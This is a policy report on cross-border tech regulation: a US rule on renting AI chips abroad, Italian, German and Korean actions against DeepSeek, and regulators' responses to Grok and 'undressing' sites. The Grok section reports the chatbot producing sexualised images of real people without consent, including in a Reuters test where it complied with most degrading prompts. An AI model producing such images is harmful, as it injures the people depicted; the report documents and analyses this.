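Companies in the five named countries have the clearest grievance. A Malaysian cloud company that serves only local hospitals and banks now has to wait for an American licence before it can expand, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. Commerce can reply that chips have leaked through these countries and that American companies are easier to punish for breaking the rules. Those arguments may justify closer checks on suspicious buyers, but they are weak reasons to make every local buyer apply for a licence.

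The rule also pressures host governments. Renting computing power to a Chinese company is normally legal in Malaysia, and the country has no duty to enforce US export policy. But Commerce says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in its export system. Malaysia would then have to police a business that its own law allows, or risk losing access to American chips and markets.

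Data centre operators can also say that they relied on the US government's advice, since they borrowed money and signed contracts while BIS was advising in its opinions that renting was not an export. Parekh argues that most of what the press now presents as a scandal was a system the US government chose for good reasons. The 90-day period gives operators time to apply for a licence, but it does not help them repay a loan if they have to drop their largest customer.

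By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia had reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. The total does not separate Chinese customers, whom the rule is meant to target, from others. But a halt to all shipments also affects companies with no Chinese business, at least until they get licences.

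Some critics doubt that the rule serves American interests. Before he resigned, Huang argued that American companies should compete abroad so that Chinese rivals would not take the market. He had a commercial interest in selling chips, but a customer in Bangkok who can't get them may indeed turn to a Chinese supplier. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones harm the United States. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule. He said it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

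Some evidence suggests that the restriction could hurt Chinese laboratories. In an interview introduced by Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, a journalist at The Information explains why DeepSeek and Moonshot have more money than computing power to spend it on. If so, they can't easily replace the computing power they rent. But the rule does not ban large rentals. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the effect depends largely on how strictly it applies a rule that other parts of the government wrote.

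## Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 Italy tried to stop DeepSeek, a foreign AI company, from serving people in Italy. The earlier cases in this report involved attempts by American companies or the American government to keep foreigners from using American technology.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its chatbot app worldwide on 15 January. By the end of the month, the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* reports that Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer group, complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

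### From the first questions to the order

On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two companies that run DeepSeek, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025) explains that the regulator asked which personal data they collected, where they got it, what they used it for and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it in China. It also asked what they had used to train their models, and gave them 20 days to reply.

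The companies behind DeepSeek replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed the app from Italian stores. They also claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not apply to them.

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it called malicious attacks, but existing users could still log in. In its order that day, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), the authority concluded that the companies behind DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered their service to people in Italy. It declared their handling of personal data unlawful and told them to stop processing the data of anyone in the country. Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, later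 told an interviewer that it had no other option because the companies had not recognised its jurisdiction (Italpress).

The order applied only to two companies in China, which had just denied being subject to the law. It required nothing of Apple, Google or any internet provider, although the press release, Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), said in its headline that the authority "blocks" DeepSeek. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so DeepSeek could have obeyed only by blocking access from Italy. It had removed its app from the app stores before the order, and it left the website and existing accounts running afterwards. The order therefore seems to have changed nothing that an Italian user would have noticed.

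OpenAI responded differently in 2023, when the Garante issued a similar order against ChatGPT. The company switched the service off in Italy, improved its privacy notices and let users keep their conversations out of training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and that OpenAI appealed.

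### Why the GDPR covers a company with no office in Europe

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or if it monitors their behaviour there. Protection depends on the person's location rather than nationality, so the law covers a Chinese tourist who uses DeepSeek in Rome but generally not an Italian who uses it in Shanghai.

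DeepSeek's claim that the GDPR did not apply had some basis. Under the regulation's preamble, a company offers a service to Europeans only if it intends to serve them. The fact that they can open its website is not enough to show intent, but the use of a local language or currency can be evidence of it. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, and the company did not advertise in Italy. The Garante's order did not address whether DeepSeek intended to serve Italians. It treated the fact that the website worked as enough to show that DeepSeek was offering a service.

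The Garante was probably right that the law applied, but it gave weak reasons when better evidence was available. DeepSeek had put its app in the Italian app stores, and a developer can choose the countries where an app appears. The Berlin regulator later noted that the app had a German store description and that people could use it in German.

A company covered by Article 3(2) has the same main duties as a European one, such as telling users what it does with their data and keeping that data secure. Article 27 also requires it, with narrow exceptions, to appoint a representative in the EU in writing. *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* (Romano) explains that authorities and users can deal with the representative alongside the company or in its place. Article 31 requires the company to cooperate with the authorities. The Garante found that DeepSeek had broken Articles 27 and 31, along with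 several others.

An authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to appoint a representative. The limits double if the company disobeys an order, and Italian law can add a criminal penalty. The representative is mainly a point of contact and does not normally have to pay the company's fines.

A company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the data protection authority of that country. DeepSeek had no such office, so each national authority could open its own case. Germany's federal states have their own regulators, and eight of these regulators began a joint review in February because DeepSeek had no representative, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*.

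The Greek authority got DeepSeek to appoint a representative under the GDPR. A week after the authority's order of 21 May 2025, DeepSeek told it that Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a company in Vienna, would take the role (Digital Policy Alert's *Greece*). Only a company subject to the GDPR needs such a representative. The appointment may have been a precaution, but it is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek had told Italy four months earlier.

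### The missing power to order a block

The Garante could order DeepSeek to stop, but it had no power to make Italian internet providers enforce the order. It wrote to Aiip, an association of providers that does not include the largest ones, about the violation. According to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the Garante did not ask for a block because no law allowed it to. Aiip said it was open to dialogue but blocked nothing.

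The Garante admitted to Longo's newspaper, Il Sole 24 Ore, that if it could not block an unlawful service in Italy, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures". Italian law does require providers to block illegal betting sites and pirated football broadcasts. The Garante hoped that the communications authority, which has more powers, might help, and considered asking Parliament for a new law.

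There are good reasons to be careful with such a law. An internet provider can block DeepSeek's website but can't make DeepSeek store data more safely. Blocking the site would therefore cut off every user in Italy, including those who knew about the storage in China and accepted it, though many could get around the block with a VPN. Blocking systems can also cut off legitimate services by mistake. In October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system, which is used to block illegal football streams, made Google Drive unavailable for several hours.

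Some of DeepSeek's violations were easy to correct, such as the missing representative and the lack of a privacy policy in Italian. Blocking an entire service over these would be severe. Storing users' data in China is a stronger reason for a block, because users can do little to protect their data once it is there. A law could limit blocks to serious violations and require a court's approval. The Garante could then still block services, and users would have some protection against misuse of that power.

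The Garante does not appear to have fined DeepSeek or settled with it. Christakis and Raj found the Italian order still in force in January 2026. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary published that July, lists the order among the year's main actions but mentions no fine or final decision. That same month, the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service with invented characters, €158,000, partly for appointing an EU representative late (Radiocor, 2026). DeepSeek was also late, so the Garante has at least one easy-to-prove ground for a fine.

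### The competition authority's settlement

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, had more success. It objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about *hallucinations*, which are false or invented statements in a chatbot's answers. DeepSeek already showed one notice below the chat box and another in answers on sensitive subjects, but both were in English and described the text merely as AI-generated and "for reference only".

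The authority sent DeepSeek a notice on 2 April 2025 and got no reply. On 16 June it published the notice in its official bulletin, as Italian procedure allows. In late August DeepSeek asked to see the file. In September it attended a hearing, and an Italian law firm submitted DeepSeek's proposals, which AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025) sets out.

DeepSeek promised to show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another on the registration page and a third in answers on medical, legal or financial subjects. It also promised to translate its terms of use, train its staff in Italian consumer law and work to reduce hallucinations. The authority made these promises binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding a violation (AGCM (2025)). If DeepSeek breaks them, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority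 secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), which also covers settlements with two other AI companies, says that the warnings below the chat windows are now in place.

DeepSeek may have cooperated here because it could comply by adding a few banners, without moving any servers or changing what it does with users' data. By the time it answered, it had also been through the South Korean case and had appointed its representative in Vienna.

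The settlement left DeepSeek with conflicting requirements from two Italian authorities. The Garante had forbidden it to process the data of people in Italy, while the competition authority required it to show them a warning whenever they used the chatbot, which it can't do without processing their data. DeepSeek also promised to display the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address, and it could use the same addresses to block those people. According to the competition authority, the Italian version of DeepSeek's website would be its first national version anywhere, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it is not in the Italian market.

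A dispute over powers also complicated the Garante's hopes for help from the communications authority, which is responsible in Italy for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The communications authority considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine covered by the act, but the competition authority disagreed. Its staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The competition authority also pointed out that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user turns that function on, and that it can write poems or solve equations without searching. These are good reasons to doubt that the act covers the whole chatbot, but they are weaker when the search function is on. The communications authority reserved the right to act,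 so the question remains open.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

DeepSeek had removed its app from the Italian stores but left it in the German ones. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked the company to either remove the app, stop sending users' data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act to two companies within her reach, the Irish subsidiaries of Apple and Google that run the stores.

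The stores had to examine the notice but could decide whether to act on it. A store that leaves illegal content up after a notice may become liable for it, but generally only if the illegality is clear without a detailed legal examination. Apple and Google kept the app, and it was still available in Germany in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

Kamp's legal argument was open to dispute. She relied on the rule that a company may transfer personal data to a country such as China only with safeguards that maintain the European level of protection. Christakis and Raj reply that there is no "transfer" when a person in Berlin types directly into a service run from China. They cite guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under these guidelines, a transfer takes place when an organisation subject to the GDPR passes data to another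 outside the EU, and a private user is not such an organisation.

The objection answers only part of Kamp's case. She also said that DeepSeek sends the data on to "Chinese data processors". If these are separate companies, DeepSeek itself may be making a transfer each time. Even if it makes no transfer, DeepSeek must keep the data secure under Article 32, on which the Garante had relied. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* regards that article as especially significant given China's laws.

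If Apple and Google had removed the app, Germans could no longer have downloaded it from the companies' app stores, even though no court had ruled on the dispute. The website would have kept working, as it did in Italy.

### How South Korea got DeepSeek to change its service

DeepSeek also entered South Korea in January 2025 without a local representative. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, emailed DeepSeek questions on 31 January. The commission found that DeepSeek was passing device data and the full text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a company owned by TikTok's owner ByteDance, without users' consent. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine for cloud services, security and improvements to its interface. The commission considered it unnecessary to send the prompts.

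On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the commission's request. Existing users kept their access, as in Italy, but DeepSeek then started to fix the problems. It appointed a local representative, let users keep their prompts out of training and wrote a privacy policy in Korean. It also introduced an age check, because its terms barred children under 14 but nothing had stopped them from registering. On 10 April it blocked new transfers of prompts to Volcano Engine.

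The commission published its findings on 24 April and told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already passed on. DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, which became binding, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they had stopped. The commission planned to inspect compliance at least twice a year.

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference from Europe partly to the commission's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. But the commission also asked for things DeepSeek could do, such as translating a policy, asking for consent and deleting a set of prompts. DeepSeek can't change the Chinese laws that give the authorities access to its data, and Berlin's demand for equivalent protection came close to requiring that. The Korean settlement let DeepSeek keep storing data in China as long as it told users and had a legal basis. If the Garante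 insisted on storage elsewhere, the same willingness to cooperate might not have been enough in Italy.

DeepSeek's first response to Italy still hurt the company. It had 20 days to explain itself, but after one day it replied that the law did not apply to it. If it had answered the questions, it might have avoided the order, or at least an urgent one.

### The AI Act's separate representative

The GDPR concerns personal data. The EU's 2024 AI Act also regulates the models themselves, including *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and can serve as the basis for chatbots. Romano notes that the Act's rules for these models applied only from August 2025, so they played no part in the Italian order.

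Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a company outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. DeepSeek's appointment of Prighter as its representative under the GDPR does not meet this requirement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that representatives have different tasks under different EU laws.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
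| Who needs a representative | A company outside the EU that offers services to people there or monitors them | A company outside the EU that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Main tasks | Answer authorities and users about personal data | Check and keep the model's technical documentation, and answer the Commission's AI Office |
| Free and open-source models | No exemption | Exempt, unless the model poses "systemic risk" |
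| Maximum fine for having none | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Who enforces it | National authorities | European Commission |

Under the AI Act, the representative must also resign if it believes the company is breaching its obligations, and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission an early warning even if the company says nothing.

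The exemption matters because DeepSeek publicly releases the weights of its main models. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1 builds on V3 and needed comparatively little further training. DeepSeek would therefore probably not need a representative for R1, as long as its licence and published information meet the act's conditions. A larger model could lose the exemption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

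Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. But for models that were on the market before August 2025, including the original V3 and R1, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers also cover only the act's rules, so it could not use them to enforce the Garante's order on personal data.

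### Enforcement without assets in Europe

The Garante and the Commission would both have difficulty collecting a fine if DeepSeek refused to pay. The company told the competition authority that it had no offices outside China, and Chinese courts have no duty to collect a European fine. The chatbot is free, so there are no subscription payments to intercept. Regulators might be able to seize money that European businesses owe DeepSeek for API access, but those businesses could instead pay another company to host the same models.

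European regulators have already faced this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and have struggled to collect. In October 2025 a British tribunal confirmed that the UK's version of the GDPR covers Clearview because it helps clients monitor people in Britain, even if those clients are foreign police forces (Taylor Wessing). The ruling strengthens the UK regulator's legal claim but does not give it access to Clearview's assets.

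An unpaid fine could still matter if DeepSeek later wanted a European office or large European customers. Criminal liability could make travel to Italy risky for a manager. In the *Lotus* case, Turkey could arrest the French officer only after his ship arrived in Constantinople. But a company that does without European revenue can tolerate both the fine and the liability for a long time.

Authorities can also try to change how people and organisations use DeepSeek. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, warned people that if they uploaded someone else's data to DeepSeek, it could end up in China without that person's knowledge. A clinic in Milan that pasted patients' records into the chatbot would itself be responsible under the GDPR, and the Garante could inspect and fine it. Such enforcement protects patients and customers better than an order that DeepSeek ignores,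 but it does little for people who enter their own private information.

Christakis and Raj argue that regulation has kept DeepSeek's market share low in the West, while its downloads worldwide grew by 960% in nine months. The evidence that regulation is the cause is weak, since the app stayed in the German app stores and the website stayed open in Italy. DeepSeek's strongest markets include China, Belarus and Russia, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, while in the West it has to compete with American chatbots. Bad publicity from the investigations may have put some people off, but the orders themselves restricted few people.

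### What open weights change

Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, Italians can use its models without using its service. A European cloud company can run R1 on its own servers, so prompts need not go to China and DeepSeek doesn't process the users' data. The Garante's order covers only processing in the context of DeepSeek's own service, so it doesn't apply to this hosting. The hosting company must itself follow the GDPR, and its office, staff and bank accounts are within the authorities' reach.

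Few people can run the full R1 model at home. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the combined memory of eight H100 chips. DeepSeek also released much smaller, less capable versions that run on an ordinary laptop.

For an Italian business, a hosted copy may be a better answer to the storage problem than a network block, since it removes the storage risk and the business can still use the model. But the existence of copies also limits what an authority can do about the model itself. If the Commission ordered DeepSeek to withdraw a model, DeepSeek could delete the files from its own pages and European hosts could be told to stop offering it, but copies would remain on private computers in Europe and elsewhere. In January 2025, the Garante asked about personal data that DeepSeek may have collected from the web for training. If a model has memorised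 some of that data, every downloaded copy contains it, and withdrawing the model would not remove it from those copies.

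## Grok and the "undressing" sites

DeepSeek left its website open to Italians after Italy's order. When several governments objected to part of X's service in January 2026, Elon Musk's social network kept its chatbot, Grok, running but switched off one function in some countries.

Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok. Around the turn of the year, X users replied to photos of real people, mostly women, by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher cited by The Decoder, put the rate at about 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. "At least" is too strong, because the campaign group behind the figure extrapolated it from a sample.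 The figure also includes sexualised images that appeared to show children, some of which may fall outside the legal definition of abuse material.

Small "undressing" or "nudify" sites sell the same kind of image and offer little else. The person pictured suffers the same harm, but X has advertisers, subscribers and a European subsidiary to lose, while an undressing site may have only a website and a way to take payments.

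### The blocks and X's first response

People could use Grok in three ways. The Grok account on X answered posts publicly, "Grok in X" was a chat inside X, and xAI ran a standalone app and website.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok (Fortune, 2026). That week, X first restricted image generation to paying users. According to TechSpot, this only stopped free users from making public requests to the Grok account. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, in its app and in the standalone Grok app.

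Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Regulators in both countries considered the existing safeguards ineffective, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Malaysia had already sent notices to X and xAI. *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (Space Daily, 2026) reports that the Philippines became the third country to ban Grok.

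None of the three blocked X itself. Internet providers can block Grok's own website, but they cannot separate the Grok account from the rest of X, because both use the same encrypted connections. The blocks therefore probably did little to stop the public replies that had started the scandal. They also took the standalone chatbot away from people who used it for translation or homework.

X announced new restrictions on 14 January, within days of the Asian blocks and two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation that could lead to a large fine, so it is hard to say which of these prompted the change. Hours before the announcement, the British prime minister told Parliament that X was acting to comply fully with British law, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

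### What X switched off

DW quotes two measures from X's statement. The first, which applied to all users, stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The second was a geofence that blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes, through the Grok account or Grok in X, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

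The Record found it unclear how the two measures differed. The first seems to have applied worldwide but only to the public account, while the second also covered Grok in X but only in some countries. If so, a user in a country without a suitable law could still have edited a stranger's photo in Grok in X. Neither of the sentences describing the measures mentions the standalone app.

| Way of using Grok | X's measures of 14 January | Britain's Online Safety Act |
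|---|---|---|
| Grok account, in public replies | Editing off everywhere, generation off where illegal | Duties on illegal content apply |
| Grok in X | Generation off where illegal | Duties apply if users can share the image on X |
| Standalone app and website | Not mentioned | Covers age checks for pornography, but generally not the making of illegal images |

X did not say which countries it meant, though TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one. X's wording was awkward even there, because British law already banned sharing an intimate image without consent, but making or requesting one only became an offence on 6 February. Countries also define an intimate image differently, and a law about nudity may not cover an image of someone in a bikini. A geofence that follows each country's law is therefore unclear wherever the law is unclear, and outsiders cannot check it without a list of countries.

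### Tests of the limits

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the most detailed test, which Reuters published. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.

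The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). Reuters could not tell whether anything had changed. With so few prompts, a difference at least this large between the two rounds would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

The test shows that Grok's safeguards were poor two weeks after X's announcement. It cannot show how well the geofence worked, because the published counts combine both countries and X had promised the geofence only where such images were illegal. A test of the geofence would compare the results of sending the same photos and prompts from London and from a place without the geofence. In one example, a reporter in London got images of a male colleague in a bikini after telling Grok that the man had been abused as a child. If that happened on 14 January, the geofence may not have been working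 yet.

Other reports are less systematic. Users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), possibly only because X had not finished introducing the change. Guardian reporters uploaded photos of clothed women to Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, and asked for bikinis. LBC reports that the tool went further and made short videos of the women undressing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found such material on Grok's platform. The platform could have been hosting images made before the January limits, so this doesn't show that the limits had failed.

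Ofcom was better placed to test the British limit. It planned to audit X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its October update on the case gives no audit results.

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Their makers had evidently trained or filtered them to refuse such requests regardless of local law, so X could have solved the problem without a geofence.

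### How access returned in Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that officials had met X's representatives two days earlier and that X had confirmed the required measures were in place. The regulator said it would keep monitoring the service.

Indonesia began to restore access to Grok on 1 February, about three weeks after blocking it. X had sent the communications minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal enforcement and a procedure for incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would check each promise and could block Grok again.

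Both governments restored access largely on X's word and planned to check its compliance afterwards. Reuters' second round of tests, four days after Malaysia restored access, suggests that they trusted X too readily, although none of the reporters was in Malaysia. X did accept that it had to follow local law, which DeepSeek had not done at first in Italy, and Indonesia had a registered company to deal with.

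### The British and EU investigations

The Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly regulates search services, publishers of pornography and services where users share content with one another. If Grok posts an illegal image in a public reply, X has to deal with it. If the standalone app makes the same image for one user, the act generally does not cover it unless the image is pornographic, in which case the provider must keep children out. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone app for creating illegal images.

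Digital Policy Alert goes too far in summarising this as a decision that xAI is outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, because Ofcom was still asking xAI questions and considering an investigation into its age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened an investigation into X and xAI on the same day. The investigation covers how they used personal data to develop and run Grok, so it can also examine the standalone app.

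By the autumn Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could see some pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this at once. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child protection part of the case without a finding and narrowed the investigation to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision that X broke the law.

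The EU case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In its press release of 26 January, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks whether X did this before it built Grok into the network, and whether it submitted the special risk report that such a change requires. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She concludes that X has to assess Grok even if it belongs to another company, because Grok is either part of X or a related system, and X has to assess both.

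On that evidence the Commission seems to have a good case, at least on the missing assessment. Vergnolle still treated the investigation as undecided on 3 December, and she writes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the act less. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week. She doubts that new rules are the best answer while regulators have yet to enforce the old ones. That is a fair point about X, but the ban can also cover small undressing sites, which never had a duty to assess risks because that duty applies only to very large platforms.

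### Undressing sites in Australia and Britain

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, acted against such sites before the Grok scandal. In September 2025 it formally warned a company in Britain that ran some of the world's most visited undressing services. They received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and some users had made fake nude images of Australian school students. eSafety said the company had done too little to stop people from creating child sexual exploitation material and could face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. By late November the company had cut off access from Australia.

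Also in November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the provider of the site Undress.cc. The company had blocked British internet addresses from the site soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took this into account when it set the fine, according to The Independent. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* lists a £50,000 penalty for not checking visitors' ages and a £5,000 penalty for not answering an information request in time. The company sent the missing information only after Ofcom's provisional decision of 17 September.

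The main penalty was for letting children use a pornographic service, and neither penalty was for undressing people. The law Ofcom applied protected the site's visitors rather than the people in its pictures, so a proper age check would have met the site's duty even if adults went on making fake nudes of women they knew.

Ofcom has since imposed much larger fines on providers of ordinary pornography, with the same division.

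| Provider | For missing age checks | For not answering properly | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech (Undress.cc) | £50,000 | £5,000 | Ofcom, November 2025 |
| Youngtek Solutions (four adult sites) | £500,000 | £100,000 | Ofcom, May 2026 |
| Provider of fapello.com | £600,000 | £30,000 | Ofcom, July 2026 |
| Another pornography provider | £700,000 | £30,000 | Ofcom, September 2026 |

In each case, the fine for not answering was between 4% and 17% of the total. This makes sense when the regulator can see the violation for itself, such as a missing age check, but it works less well when the evidence is inside the company. A provider that expects its answers to prove a serious violation might prefer to pay £30,000 instead of answering.

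### The steps in the Online Safety Act

Ofcom usually starts with an information notice, a binding demand for documents or answers. The company must reply accurately, completely and on time. Failing to do so can lead to a fine and can be a criminal offence.

If the evidence points to a violation, Ofcom sends the company a provisional decision, considers its reply and makes a final decision. It can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If the company does not pay, Ofcom can try to recover the money, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s Ofcom fines adult website over missing age checks*.

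Ofcom has to go to court for the next two steps. A judge can order payment firms and advertisers to stop working with the service. If that is not enough, or clearly would not be, the judge can order internet providers to block it. Both orders have to be appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Italy's Garante had no such power over internet providers.

Ofcom has sent information notices to X but has not fined it over Grok. It has used both notices and fines against Itai Tech and the pornography providers. It has not announced a court order in any of these cases, and it said in February that it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. Blocking X would cut off millions of people who have never used Grok to make a picture. An undressing site has few legitimate users to protect. Such sites usually sell credits,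 so an order to payment firms could badly damage the business even if some visitors got around a block.

An American company may also deny that the first two steps bind it. 4chan, an anonymous message board, sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025, arguing that a British regulator cannot compel a US company that has nothing in Britain and whose conduct the US Constitution protects. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October for not answering an information request. 4chan's argument is strongest against collecting the fine in the United States, where Ofcom would need an American court's help. It is much weaker against a British court's order to internet providers in Britain. X is more exposed than 4chan because it has British advertisers and subscribers.

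### When leaving a country is enough

X could obey a ban by removing one function and keep its other business in Britain, but an undressing site has no other function and can obey only by leaving. The two small providers that the regulators had pursued over undressing services both left fairly quickly, perhaps because one country was a small part of their market and a geofence costs little.

Whether the geofence counts as compliance depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. Britain's age-check rule protects children in Britain from pornography. If Undress.cc turns away British visitors, it does what the rule requires, except that people using a VPN can still get in. Ofcom made no finding on whether the site still complies. It is monitoring the geofence, which is sensible because the company could quietly remove it.

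X must also keep illegal images away from people in Britain and take them down quickly, wherever they were made, because its users see posts from other countries. A geofence on making images in Britain is therefore not enough to satisfy the act. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce further measures, which also address the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes on platforms.

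But X can meet that duty by hiding an image only in Britain. When Ofcom announced the investigation, it accepted that platforms can protect people in Britain while users elsewhere still see the content, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. If someone in Texas makes and posts a sexual image of a teacher in Leeds, her relatives in Canada could still see it even if X hides it from her pupils.

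A geofence restricts users by their own location, even when the person in the photo lives elsewhere. The head of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre raised this objection to X's limits in the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’*. She said users in other countries could presumably still alter images of people who live where doing so is illegal. She also expected users to get around the limits with VPNs.

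How much the site's withdrawal from Australia helps a victim depends on where the person making the images lives. It stops a boy in Melbourne from using the site to make a fake nude of a classmate, unless he finds a way around it or another site. The Australian school cases were of this kind, so eSafety's action probably did some good. The withdrawal does much less for an actress or a politician, because the people who make images of her may live anywhere, or for a woman whose former partner has moved abroad.

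To fix this, the provider has to stop the function everywhere, as X said it had done for editing by the Grok account. It can't block only images of Australians, because a photo does not reveal where its subject lives. This would inconvenience someone who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it, but that loss is small compared with the harm prevented.

Withdrawing a service from a country also does not remove images that already exist. A student in Melbourne who appears in them still has to get copies removed from phones and other websites, and the company that could identify who made them no longer does business in her country.

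The provider's home country can do more, because it can forbid the company to supply the tool to anyone. The company that withdrew from Australia was based in Britain, and in January 2026 the British government said it would make supplying nudification tools a crime. Such a law could also protect Australians from users in other countries, unless the company moved out of Britain.

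## Satellite internet after a shutdown in Myanmar and Iran

A British judge can order internet providers to block an undressing site because those providers are in Britain. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, doesn't need local providers. A dish small enough to fit in a backpack exchanges signals with satellites, which pass the traffic to a ground station that may be in another country. If a government shuts down its own networks, people with a dish can stay online. The government can confiscate dishes or jam the signal, but only SpaceX can switch the dishes off remotely.

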